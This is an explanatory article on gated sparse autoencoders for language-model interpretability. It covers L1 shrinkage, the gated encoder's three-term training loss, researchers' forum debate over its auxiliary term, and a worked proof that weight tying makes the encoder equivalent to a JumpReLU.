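# Gated sparse autoencoders and their equivalence to JumpReLU under weight tying

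## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why does its L1 penalty understate active features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the activations of a larger one. In a language model, an activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for each piece of text. The SAE approximates this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script. A team at Google DeepMind introduced the gated sparse autoencoder in April 2024 to address a defect of the ordinary SAE, which systematically underestimates the strength of active directions. One path of the gated encoder determines which directions are active, and another estimates how strongly.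 When the two paths share their directions, the encoder computes the same functions as a single linear layer followed by a JumpReLU, an activation function with an adjustable cut-off.

### Why many sparse directions

A single neuron is usually a poor unit of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the concepts interfere with one another, and superposition helps only when few of them are present at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023)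 therefore argues that one can recover the concepts by looking for a set of directions such that every activation vector is a combination of only a few of them. Statisticians and neuroscientists already knew this problem as sparse dictionary learning, where the set of directions is called the dictionary.

Sparsity also makes the problem solvable. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions to a layer of 512 neurons. The 512 activations can determine 131,072 coefficients only if nearly all the coefficients are zero. Even then, finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Bricken and colleagues settled for a simple one-layer encoder, partly because it scales to billions of data points. They also worried that a more sophisticated iterative search might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

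### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Take an activation vector x with n entries and an SAE with M hidden units, where M is much larger than n. The standard design computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each hidden unit is called a latent, or in many papers a "feature". The encoder's linear map computes a pre-activation for each latent, and the ReLU turns it into the latent's activation by keeping positive values and setting all others to zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's column of W_dec, sums the results and adds the bias b_dec, which acts as a centre point. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary.

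Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty. Because latent activations are never negative, this penalty is their sum times a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but that count jumps when a latent switches on and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The L1 sum is used instead because it does have a slope.

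The L1 penalty can be lowered without making the activations sparser. Halving a latent's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder column halves that latent's contribution to the penalty, but leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged. Repeating this rescaling makes the penalty arbitrarily small. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder column to length one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that weights each activation by the length of its decoder column, so that the rescaling no longer changes the penalty.

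### How researchers score an SAE

Two numbers do most of the work. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, and lower means sparser. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Write CE for the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss):

loss recovered = 1 − (CE with reconstruction − CE of the intact model) / (CE with the activation set to zero − CE of the intact model)

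Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for an SAE that always outputs zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports results for standard SAEs trained on layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B model. The intact model's loss was 2.54. Zeroing the activation raised the loss to 19.59, while replacing it with one SAE's reconstruction gave 2.89, so loss recovered was about 98%, at an L0 of 46. An SAE trained with λ three times as large had an L0 of 10 and a loss recovered of 92%. Training a series of SAEs with different λ gives a trade-off curve between L0 and loss recovered, and one method beats another when its loss recovered is higher at every L0.

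High percentages can mislead, because zeroing a central activation damages a language model so badly that even a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report training an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on this measure, but the model's loss with the SAE in place matched that of a model trained with only a tenth of GPT-4's compute. They also point out that the trade-off curve means little in the limit of infinite width, where an SAE could assign one latent to every possible vector and reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent, without finding any structure.

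### Shrinkage

Now consider the simplest possible SAE, with one latent whose true value is 1 and a decoder that is already correct. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

The loss (1 − f)² + λf has derivative −2(1 − f) + λ with respect to f, which is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. For λ = 1, the loss is therefore lowest at f = 1/2, where the SAE reconstructs only half of the input. Exact reconstruction, f = 1, gives a loss of 1, while f = 1/2 gives 1/4 in error plus 1/2 in penalty, or 3/4. The smaller activation does not increase sparsity, because one latent is active in both cases.

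If the true value is g, the same calculation gives f = g − λ/2, or zero when g is below λ/2. This is called soft thresholding. It subtracts the same amount from every active value, so weak activations lose proportionally more than strong ones. A penalty on the number of active latents would instead give hard thresholding, which keeps g unchanged if g² exceeds λ and otherwise outputs zero. Statisticians knew soft thresholding long before SAEs from the Lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty. Lasso stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", where "shrinkage" refers to reducing the active values and "selection" to setting the others to zero.

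In a real SAE nobody knows the true values, so measuring shrinkage takes an indirect route. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues define the relative reconstruction bias γ by asking what single factor, applied to all reconstructions, would minimise the squared error. That factor is 1/γ, and solving for it gives

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E(x̂ · x)

where E denotes the average over inputs. In the one-latent example with λ = 1, γ is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. A γ of 1 means that no overall rescaling would help. A γ below 1 means that the reconstructions are too small as a group and that scaling them up would bring them closer to the originals.

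### Wright and Sharkey's remedy

Wright and Sharkey gave the first detailed account of the problem in SAEs in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (February 2024). They derived the one-latent result above and looked for the effect in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the output of each of the model's six layers and compared the length of each reconstruction with the length of its input. On five of the layers, the reconstructions averaged between 84% and 89% of the original length.

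Unlike γ, that figure somewhat overstates shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues note that even an unbiased reconstruction, if imperfect, has a smaller mean squared length than its input, because its length excludes the part of the input it fails to reconstruct.

Wright and Sharkey's remedy was to insert one adjustable scaling factor per latent between the encoder and decoder of a trained SAE, freeze the encoder, and continue training without the L1 penalty. Every variant that let the encoder train lost much of its sparsity. Training only the scaling factors, which doesn't change when latents fire, reduced the squared error by 6% on average and the damage to the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 16%. Training the decoder as well raised these reductions to 9% and 24%.

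These gains are real but modest, and the one-latent theory explains only part of the pattern. It predicts that weakly activating latents need the largest corrections, and Wright and Sharkey found this (a correlation of −0.71 between the logarithm of activation strength and the learned scaling). It also predicts that how often a latent fires doesn't affect the correction, but they found a correlation of 0.79 between firing frequency and the scaling. The derivation treats each latent in isolation, while latents in a real dictionary overlap.

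Gao and colleagues isolated the effect more directly by recording which latents an SAE had switched on, keeping that selection and the decoder fixed, and searching for the activations that minimised the error. On average, the activations went up in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest pre-activations and need no L1 penalty. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model with known features. The L1-trained SAE's activations rose by 22.5% and its squared error fell by 91%, while the TopK activations did not change on average.

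We can't credit all of that 91% to shrinkage, because the same procedure cut the TopK error by 65% with no average change in magnitude. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on language models, correcting the magnitudes closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. This is to be expected if, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues suggest, an SAE trained under the penalty also learns worse encoder and decoder directions, since rescaling its outputs can't correct those directions.

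The L1 penalty can still be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding an L1 penalty back to TopK SAEs made important latents more reproducible between training runs. Without a penalty on activation magnitude, a TopK SAE can represent a dominant direction either with one well-aligned latent or with several poorly aligned ones whose errors cancel. The second solution needs a larger sum of activations, so the reported result is consistent with the L1 penalty steering training away from it.

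### One number for two jobs

The ReLU causes trouble of its own, related to that of the penalty. Suppose that a latent's encoder direction is a fixed unit vector, and let p be the length of the input along it. A ReLU encoder can then scale p by a factor m and add a bias b, and nothing else. Setting t = −b/m, its output is

m(p − t) if p is above t, and 0 otherwise.

The number t is both the threshold below which the latent is inactive and the point from which the encoder measures magnitude. Soft thresholding in the one-latent example is this function with m = 1 and t = λ/2.

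Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues give a toy example. When a concept is absent, p is noise from other, overlapping concepts, normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 1. When the concept is present, p is distributed around 2 with standard deviation 1/2. Measuring magnitude correctly requires t = 0, but then the latent fires on half of the inputs that don't contain the concept. Raising t to 1 reduces that rate to about 16%, but a true value of 2 is then read as 1. Setting m = 2 corrects that value but not those around it, since 1.5 is read as 1 and 2.5 as 3. Wright and Sharkey's scaling factors adjust m in the same way, so they have the same limitation.

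The example is an illustration its inventors had not tested on real models, and actual concepts are present far less than half the time. But noise near the cut-off also occurs in practice. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Of the tokens (words or fragments of words) that activated it above a level of 5, 98% were in that script, compared with 25% of those that barely activated it. An L1 penalty does little to suppress such faint misfires because it is proportional to the size of the activation.

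In the toy case, a cut-off at 1 with magnitudes still measured from 0 would remove most of the false alarms and give the correct magnitudes for 1.5, 2 and 2.5. No ReLU encoder can do that, whatever its training loss, because it uses the same t as the cut-off and as the point from which magnitudes are measured, while the gated encoder can set the two separately.

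## How does a gated encoder separate detection from magnitude?

A gated encoder applies two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a bias) to the same input. One map determines which latents are active, the other determines how strongly, and the encoder multiplies the two results. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define it as

f̃(x) = 1[W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag)

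Here 1[·] is a step function, equal to 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The step and the map inside it make up the gate path, and the ReLU and its map make up the magnitude path. The decoder is the same as in a standard SAE. The value that the gate path computes before the step is the gate pre-activation:

π_gate(x) = W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate

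In the earlier toy example, the cut-off should be at 1, but magnitudes should be measured from 0. Both paths can use a unit vector in the concept's direction, with b_gate = −1 and b_mag = 0.

The main reason for the split is shrinkage. With two paths, training can apply the L1 penalty to the gate path only.

### Gated linear units

Gates of this kind are older than SAEs. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gated linear unit, which computes two linear maps of its input, passes one through a sigmoid (a smooth curve from 0 to 1) and multiplies:

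(xW + b) ⊗ sigmoid(xV + c)

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer replaced the sigmoid with other functions, including the ReLU, and used the resulting units in transformers. One variant, SwiGLU, is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful encoder might find features that the language model itself cannot access. Like the gated encoder, many language models multiply two linear maps of the same input. But the gated encoder also uses a step function, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that language models contain no such discontinuities, though they saw no sign of overfitting on held-out data.

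An SAE can't simply borrow the sigmoid, because a sigmoid never reaches zero and every latent would always be slightly active. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, had studied a unit with a hard gate. They started from the observation that an ordinary ReLU neuron is already a gate times a linear function, with one vector w in both roles:

max(w·x, 0) = 1[w·x > 0] · (w·x)

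A unit whose gate has its own vector u outputs 1[u·x > 0] · (w·x). A latent in a gated SAE is this unit with two biases and a ReLU on the linear part.

### What two directions allow

A latent with input (x₁, x₂) might have a gate direction of (1, 0) with a cut-off of 1, and a magnitude direction of (0, 1) with no bias. Its output is x₂ if x₁ is above 1 and x₂ is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The point (2, 3) gives 3. The point (0, 3) gives 0 because the gate is closed, and (2, −1) gives 0 because the ReLU removes the negative magnitude.

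This latent is active only in a corner, where two regions overlap, whereas an ordinary ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a line. As x₁ passes 1, the output jumps from 0 to x₂, so the jump can be 3 at one point on the gate's edge and 0.1 at another. A JumpReLU latent always jumps by its threshold θ.

No activation function applied to a single projection can reproduce this latent. If the output depended only on ax₁ + bx₂ for some fixed a and b, any two inputs with the same projection would give the same output. With a = b = 1, for example, (2, 3) and (3, 2) both project to 5, but the latent outputs 3 for the first and 2 for the second. The same problem arises whenever a is not zero, because moving within the corner along a line of constant projection changes x₂ and therefore the output. If a = 0, the projection depends only on x₂, so (2, 3) and (0, 3) have the same projection,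 but the latent outputs 3 for the first and 0 for the second.

The argument holds in any number of dimensions as long as the two directions are not parallel. Weight tying makes them parallel, so a tied encoder reduces to one linear layer followed by a JumpReLU.

An untied encoder has twice as many weights as a standard one, which makes the whole SAE about 50% larger. For 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, the second matrix adds 67 million parameters to the 134 million of a standard SAE. Tying replaces that matrix with one rescaling parameter per latent, which together with the second bias adds only 262,144 parameters. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presents the untied encoder first and then introduces tying as a way to save parameters. In its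 experiments, the untied encoder did slightly worse than the tied one.

### Why a penalty on the gate's output trains nothing

The obvious way to train this encoder is to keep the standard loss and move the penalty to the output of the gate:

‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖² + λ ‖1[π_gate(x) > 0]‖₁

Each gate outputs 0 or 1, so the penalty is λ times the number of open gates. This penalty is flat except where it jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. For example, lowering a gate pre-activation from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the gate open and the loss unchanged. The reconstruction error provides no gradient either, because it too depends on the gate pre-activation only through the step. In an untied encoder, W_gate and b_gate would therefore keep their initial values throughout training.

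Fiat and colleagues worked around this obstacle by drawing their gate vectors at random and training only the linear part. This let them prove results about how large a network must be to memorise a dataset. Random gates would not work for an SAE, which must also learn which latents to activate. A random gate without a bias is open on roughly half of all inputs, so an SAE with 131,072 latents would have tens of thousands of open gates at a time.

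With tied weights the failure is less complete, because the reconstruction error would still train the shared directions through the magnitude path. But nothing would train the gate bias, and no part of the loss would push the SAE towards sparsity.

### The three-term loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead train the gate path on a substitute for the step. During training they also pass the gate pre-activations through a ReLU, which does have a slope, and use the result in two additional terms:

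L(x) = ‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖² + λ ‖ReLU(π_gate(x))‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate(x)))‖²

The main reconstruction term measures the error of the SAE's actual output. The sparsity penalty is an L1 penalty on the rectified gate pre-activations. The auxiliary reconstruction term decodes those rectified values as if they were latent activations and measures the error of the result. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which in practice means using the decoder's current weights with a "stop gradient" instruction so that this term doesn't update them.

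Now take the one-latent SAE with a true value of 1, a correct decoder and λ = 1. Write a for the rectified gate pre-activation and m for the magnitude. While the gate is open, the loss is

(1 − m)² + λa + (1 − a)²

Only the main reconstruction term depends on m, and it is lowest at m = 1. The other two terms are the loss of a standard one-latent SAE, which is lowest at a = 1/2, so the L1 penalty still shrinks a to half the true value. But the step function turns any positive a into 1, so the latent outputs 1 × 1 = 1.

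For a true value g, the gate pre-activation settles at g − λ/2. The latent therefore outputs g if g is above λ/2 and 0 otherwise. It switches on for the same inputs as soft thresholding, but it returns the full value, as hard thresholding does.

Measurements on real SAEs support this. On layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a standard SAE with an L0 of 10 had a relative reconstruction bias γ of 0.77, while a gated SAE with the same L0 had a γ of 1.00. The gated SAE also had a higher loss recovered (97% against 92%), although it had a third fewer latents.

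On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research where Rajamanoharan and colleagues had announced their paper, a reader, jacob_drori, asked why the encoder needs a step if the rectified gate values are good enough to decode. The reader proposed dropping the step and multiplying each rectified gate value by a learned factor to undo the shrinkage. Like Wright and Sharkey's scaling factors, a single learned factor cannot correct both weak and strong activations.

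Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that shrinkage is only one of several biases that L1 introduces. He described the gate pre-activations as "tainted" by the penalty and argued that an encoder should take as little from them as possible. The penalty is needed only to limit how many latents are active. Whether a latent is active is one bit of information, and the step function extracts only that bit.

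### Which parameters each term trains

The three loss terms update different parameters, and weight tying changes which parameters each term updates. In a tied encoder, each row of W_mag equals the corresponding row of W_gate times a positive factor exp(r_mag), so the gate and magnitude paths use the same directions.

| Term | Trains in an untied encoder | Trains in a tied encoder |
|---|---|---|
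| Main reconstruction | W_mag, b_mag, W_dec, b_dec | shared directions, r_mag, b_mag, W_dec, b_dec |
| Sparsity penalty | W_gate, b_gate | shared directions, b_gate |
| Auxiliary reconstruction | W_gate, b_gate | shared directions, b_gate |

In the untied encoder, the separation is almost complete. The L1 penalty affects the magnitude weights and the dictionary only indirectly, by changing which inputs open each latent's gate. A latent's magnitude weights and decoder column are trained only on the inputs that open its gate.

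In the tied encoder, all three loss terms act on the shared directions, so the sparsity penalty also affects the directions along which the SAE measures magnitude. If the penalty shortens a shared direction, r_mag can lengthen it again for the magnitude path, and b_mag can correct a constant offset. Only the main reconstruction term trains these two parameters. Neither can undo a rotation, so if the penalty turns a shared direction away from the one that would measure magnitude best, the magnitude path has to use the turned direction.

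This mixing isn't necessarily harmful. Fiat and colleagues remark that a ReLU network trains better on some problems because its gate and linear part share a vector.

The decoder bias b_dec is a small exception to the table. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that the frozen copy keeps the auxiliary term's gradients from reaching W_dec and b_dec. Their pseudo-code freezes b_dec where the decoder adds it, but not where the encoder subtracts it from x. As written, the pseudo-code therefore lets both the sparsity penalty and the auxiliary term adjust b_dec through that subtraction.

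Freezing W_dec matters more because the rectified gate values are systematically too small, and a decoder that also learned from them would adapt its dictionary partly to shrunken activations. Unfreezing the decoder reduced performance in the paper's experiments.

### The additional training compute

Most of the compute in a standard SAE goes to two large matrix multiplications, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. A tied gated SAE can multiply the input by the shared directions once, then rescale and shift the result to get both sets of pre-activations, which takes very little extra compute. During training it also has to run the decoder twice, for the main and the auxiliary reconstruction, so each training step needs three large multiplications instead of two, or 50% more compute.

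Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that training takes "at most" 1.5 times the compute of a standard SAE. This is an upper limit because the frozen decoder needs no gradients for its own weights. Training time usually increases much less, because much of it goes into generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk. The auxiliary reconstruction isn't needed after training, so a tied gated SAE takes about as much compute to run as a standard one. An untied gated SAE still takes 50% more, because its encoder has two large matrices.

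Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their standard SAEs 50% more latents than their gated SAEs, typically 196,608 against 131,072, to keep the comparison fair. The Gemma-7B figures above come from SAEs of these sizes, so a larger training budget does not explain the gated SAE's advantage there.

### The dispute over the auxiliary term

In a comment on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' forum post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the gate pre-activations are meant to indicate which latents should be active, so there is no obvious reason for them to reconstruct the input well too. He thought the natural loss would include only the main reconstruction term and the sparsity penalty. He called the auxiliary reconstruction term "pretty unprincipled" and asked whether the team had tried training without it. The paper's ablations do not include that experiment.

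Shah answered that without the auxiliary term, W_gate and b_gate would get gradients only from the sparsity penalty. The penalty is lowest when every gate pre-activation is zero or negative, so training would close all the gates.

Shah's argument applies exactly to the untied encoder. In a tied encoder, the main reconstruction loss also trains the shared directions, but b_gate still gets its gradient only from the penalty. That gradient can only lower b_gate, and it reaches zero only when the gate is closed on every input.

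Marks had suspected a different failure, in which the gate pre-activations become tiny but stay positive wherever a latent is useful. The two-term loss would also allow this. In an untied encoder, multiplying W_gate and b_gate by 0.01 doesn't change which gates are open, but it cuts the penalty by 99%. The auxiliary term prevents both failures, because neither closed gates nor tiny pre-activations can reconstruct the input through a decoder with unit-length columns.

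Marks also offered two ways to interpret the loss. In the first, the sparsity penalty and the auxiliary reconstruction together are the loss of a standard SAE whose encoder is the gate path with a ReLU, and the main reconstruction is a new term that trains a second set of magnitudes. The second, which Marks credited to Jannik Brinkmann, adds the complete loss of a standard SAE to that of a gated SAE with its penalty on the binary gate. The penalty on the binary gate has no gradient, so the sum trains the parameters in the same way as the three-term loss. Both readings hold only if one ignores the freezing of the decoder. On either reading, a gated SAE contains a standard L1-trained encoder and uses it only to select which latents are active.

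Shah's answer mostly satisfied Marks, who agreed that the gate path needs some reconstruction-like term but still objected that this one optimises something nobody especially wants.

That complaint is justified, because the loss can fall when the gate opens for a latent that the input does not contain. Suppose an input is the sum of two perpendicular dictionary directions, each with the same value g above λ/2, and a third direction has a dot product of 0.6 with both. An exact reconstruction needs only the first two latents. In the auxiliary reconstruction, however, each of them falls short by λ/2, and the third latent can make up part of the shortfall. Raising its gate pre-activation from zero to a small ε lowers the squared error by about 2 × (0.6 + 0.6) × λ/2 × ε = 1.2λε but raises the penalty by only λε, so the total loss falls.

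A real gate path is a single linear map that has to work for all inputs, so it won't necessarily make this exact mistake. But the example shows that the L1 penalty can distort the choice of latents as well as their magnitudes, and the gated design does not correct the choice.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan defended the auxiliary loss term on practical grounds. Judging by standard SAEs, reconstruction with an L1 penalty teaches an encoder reasonably well which latents are active, even if it shrinks their activations. The auxiliary term gives the gate path the same task, and it worked. Rajamanoharan added that there might well be better auxiliary tasks, or entirely different losses.

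Shah had already mentioned one alternative, replacing the step with a smooth gate such as a sigmoid and penalising its output directly. The gate would then have a gradient, so the auxiliary term would be unnecessary. However, a sigmoid gate never closes completely, so getting exact zeros would still require a cut-off after training.

Three months later, in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped the auxiliary term. They kept a hard threshold and trained it with a straight-through estimator, a substitute gradient for the step. But the older training method is still in use. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a gated SAE whose latents can be negative as well as positive. It trains the gate with a penalty on the part of each pre-activation beyond the cut-off and an auxiliary reconstruction through a frozen decoder.

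## Why does tying the weights turn a gated encoder into a JumpReLU encoder?

Tying the weights makes each latent's magnitude direction a positive multiple of its gate direction. Both pre-activations then depend only on the input's projection onto that shared direction, and both increase with it. The gate pre-activation is therefore positive exactly when the magnitude pre-activation exceeds a certain threshold, so the encoder can apply that threshold to the magnitude pre-activation and drop the separate gate. This leaves one linear map followed by a JumpReLU.

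### The proof for one latent

Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the proof in an appendix to the gated SAE paper. The encoder computes each latent separately, so it is enough to prove the result for one. Write v for the centred input x − b_dec, and w_gate and w_mag for the latent's rows of W_gate and W_mag. The latent's output is

f̃ = 1[w_gate · v + b_gate > 0] · ReLU(w_mag · v + b_mag)

Weight tying means that w_mag = ρ w_gate, where ρ = exp(r_mag). Let z = w_mag · v + b_mag be the magnitude pre-activation. The gate is open when

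w_gate · v + b_gate > 0

Multiplying both sides by ρ, which is positive, gives

ρ w_gate · v + ρ b_gate > 0

Because of the tying, ρ w_gate is w_mag:

w_mag · v + ρ b_gate > 0

Adding b_mag − ρ b_gate to both sides gives

w_mag · v + b_mag > b_mag − ρ b_gate

The left side is now z. Every step also works in reverse, so the gate is open exactly when z > θ, where

θ = b_mag − ρ b_gate

and the latent's output is

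f̃ = 1[z > θ] · ReLU(z)

This is a JumpReLU applied to z. With M latents, θ is a vector with one threshold per latent.

For example, if ρ = 2, b_gate = −1 and b_mag = 0.5, then θ = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. When the projection w_gate · v is 0.9, the gate pre-activation is −0.1, so the gate is closed and the output is zero. The JumpReLU also outputs zero, because z = 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 is below 2.5. When the projection is 1.2, the gate pre-activation is 0.2, so the gate is open. Now z = 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9 is above 2.5, and both encoders output 2.9.

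The threshold also has a geometric meaning. Along the projection, the gate opens at t = −b_gate, and the magnitude path measures from d = −b_mag/ρ. In the example, t is 1 and d is −0.25. Substituting these into the formula for θ gives

θ = ρ(t − d)

So θ is the gap between the two points times the slope of the magnitude path. Here, θ = 2 × 1.25 = 2.5.

The exponential in ρ = exp(r_mag) keeps ρ positive, which the equivalence requires. If ρ were negative, the inequality in the second step would reverse, and the gate would be open when z is below θ. The latent would then be active only for z between 0 and θ, which is not possible for a JumpReLU. If ρ were zero, the magnitude would be the same for every input.

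### When the threshold is zero or negative

The proof holds for any θ, but the shape of the resulting function depends on the sign of θ. If θ is positive, the output stays at zero until z reaches θ and then jumps to θ. In the example, the output jumps from 0 to 2.5 as the projection passes 1.

If θ is zero or negative, there is no jump and the latent is a plain ReLU. Every positive z is above θ, so the gate is open whenever the ReLU's output is positive. For example, ρ = 2, b_gate = 0.5 and b_mag = −1 give θ = −2. At a projection of 0, the gate is open, but z is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. At a projection of 1, z is 1 and the output is 1. Because the gate can be open while the output is zero, counting open gates would overestimate L0 for such a latent.

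This case can cause errors in conversion, because there are two common ways to write a JumpReLU. The gated SAE paper's version has a ReLU inside it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in *Jumping Ahead*, write

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z · H(z − θ)

where H is the step function. For positive θ the two versions are identical. For negative θ they are not: with θ = −2 and z = −1, the step function equals 1 and the second formula outputs −1, where the gated encoder outputs 0. The decoder would then subtract the latent's direction from the reconstruction.

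*Jumping Ahead* avoids this by defining the function only for θ > 0. So does *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses JumpReLU as its main design for SAEs on the Qwen3 language models. A gated encoder's biases are under no such restriction. Anyone who converts a gated encoder to this form therefore has to clip the threshold at zero:

θ_clipped = max(b_mag − ρ b_gate, 0)

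The second formula then matches the gated encoder for every z. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* derives an equivalent rule for its two-sided latents. The positive side is active only when the projection exceeds both the gate's threshold and the magnitude path's threshold, so the effective threshold is the higher of the two.

The gated loss tends to produce positive thresholds. In the idealised one-latent SAE, training gave a magnitude of g and a gate pre-activation of g − λ/2, which correspond to ρ = 1 and θ = λ/2, so a stronger L1 penalty produces a larger jump. But that latent had a correct decoder and no interference from other latents. In a real SAE, θ is not guaranteed to be positive for every latent.

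### Converting an encoder in either direction

To turn a tied gated encoder into a JumpReLU encoder, compute

W_enc = exp(r_mag) ⊙ W_gate, multiplying each row by its own factor

b_enc = b_mag

θ = max(b_mag − exp(r_mag) ⊙ b_gate, 0)

and keep the decoder as it is.

The decoder bias needs some care. The main text of the gated SAE paper states the equivalence with x where the encoder's definition has x − b_dec, and the appendix sets b_dec to zero to simplify the proof. If the new encoder doesn't subtract b_dec from its input, the bias has to absorb the subtraction:

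b_enc = b_mag − W_enc b_dec

The pre-activation z is then unchanged, so the threshold is also unchanged. The threshold still has to come from the original b_mag and b_gate, because combining the new b_enc with the old b_gate would give the wrong value for almost every latent.

The pseudo-code in *Jumping Ahead* stores the logarithm of θ to keep the threshold positive during training, so θ cannot be exactly zero. A latent whose threshold is clipped to zero would need a tiny positive θ instead, and would lose any activation smaller than that. Rounding can also put the two versions of the encoder on opposite sides of the threshold when z is extremely close to θ, and their outputs then differ by the full height of the jump.

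The conversion back is just as short. Given a JumpReLU latent with weights w_enc, bias b_enc and threshold θ, set

w_gate = w_enc, r_mag = 0, b_mag = b_enc, b_gate = b_enc − θ

Then ρ = 1, and b_mag − ρ b_gate is θ again. In the running example, the latent's gate direction becomes twice as long and its gate bias becomes 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. At an original projection of 1.2, the gate pre-activation rises from 0.2 to 2.4 − 2 = 0.4. The gate is open in both cases, and the output is still 2.9.

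Since both conversions always work, tied gated encoders and JumpReLU encoders with θ ≥ 0 compute the same set of functions. An untied gated encoder cannot be converted this way unless its two directions are parallel.

### Is b_mag necessary?

When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced the gated SAE in a forum post, Leo Gao of OpenAI asked in the comments whether the encoder still needed b_mag. Rajamanoharan replied that it was unclear what to put in its place. One natural choice would be b_mag = ρ b_gate, but this removes the jump.

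The formula for θ shows why. If b_mag = ρ b_gate, then θ = 0, and

z = ρ w_gate · v + ρ b_gate = ρ (w_gate · v + b_gate)

The magnitude pre-activation is now the gate pre-activation times ρ, so the latent outputs ρ · ReLU(π_gate). In the running example, b_mag would be −2. At a projection of 1.2, the output would be 0.4 instead of 2.9, and it would fall continuously to zero as the projection fell to 1.

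jacob_drori proposed dropping the step. Rajamanoharan expected an encoder without it to do about as well as a standard SAE with a scale and shift added after training, but probably slightly worse because it has no shift. Gao agreed that the shift would help.

Another way to drop the parameter is to set b_mag = 0. The threshold is then θ = −ρ b_gate, so the jump remains whenever b_gate is negative, and the latent returns a multiple of the projection itself. However, the encoder can no longer correct a constant offset in the projection, such as one caused by other concepts that usually occur with this one. Rajamanoharan doesn't discuss this option in the reply.

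### What a jump does that a ReLU cannot

The toy example that Neel Nanda contributed to the gated SAE paper can be used to measure how much the jump helps. The projection p is centred on 0 when the concept is absent and on 2 when it is present. When the concept is present, the correct output is p. The JumpReLU in the last row below is the gated encoder given earlier for this example, with ρ = 1 and so θ = 1.

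| Encoder | Fires when the concept is absent | Stays silent when it is present | Mean squared error when it is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, cut-off 0, slope 1 | 50% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| ReLU, cut-off 1, slope 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.99 |
| ReLU, cut-off 1, slope 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| ReLU, cut-off 1, slope 1.8 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.19 |
| JumpReLU, cut-off 1, measured from 0 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.016 |

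A slope of about 1.8 is best for a ReLU with this cut-off, but its error is still about twelve times that of the JumpReLU. The JumpReLU's remaining error comes entirely from the 2.3% of cases where the concept is present but p is below 1. With a slope of 2, the ReLU is correct only at p = 2. Changing the slope changes the value of p at which the ReLU is correct, but doesn't make it correct at more than one value.

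At the same cut-off, ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activate on exactly the same inputs, so they have the same false alarms and misses. The jump allows a high cut-off without distorting the values above it.

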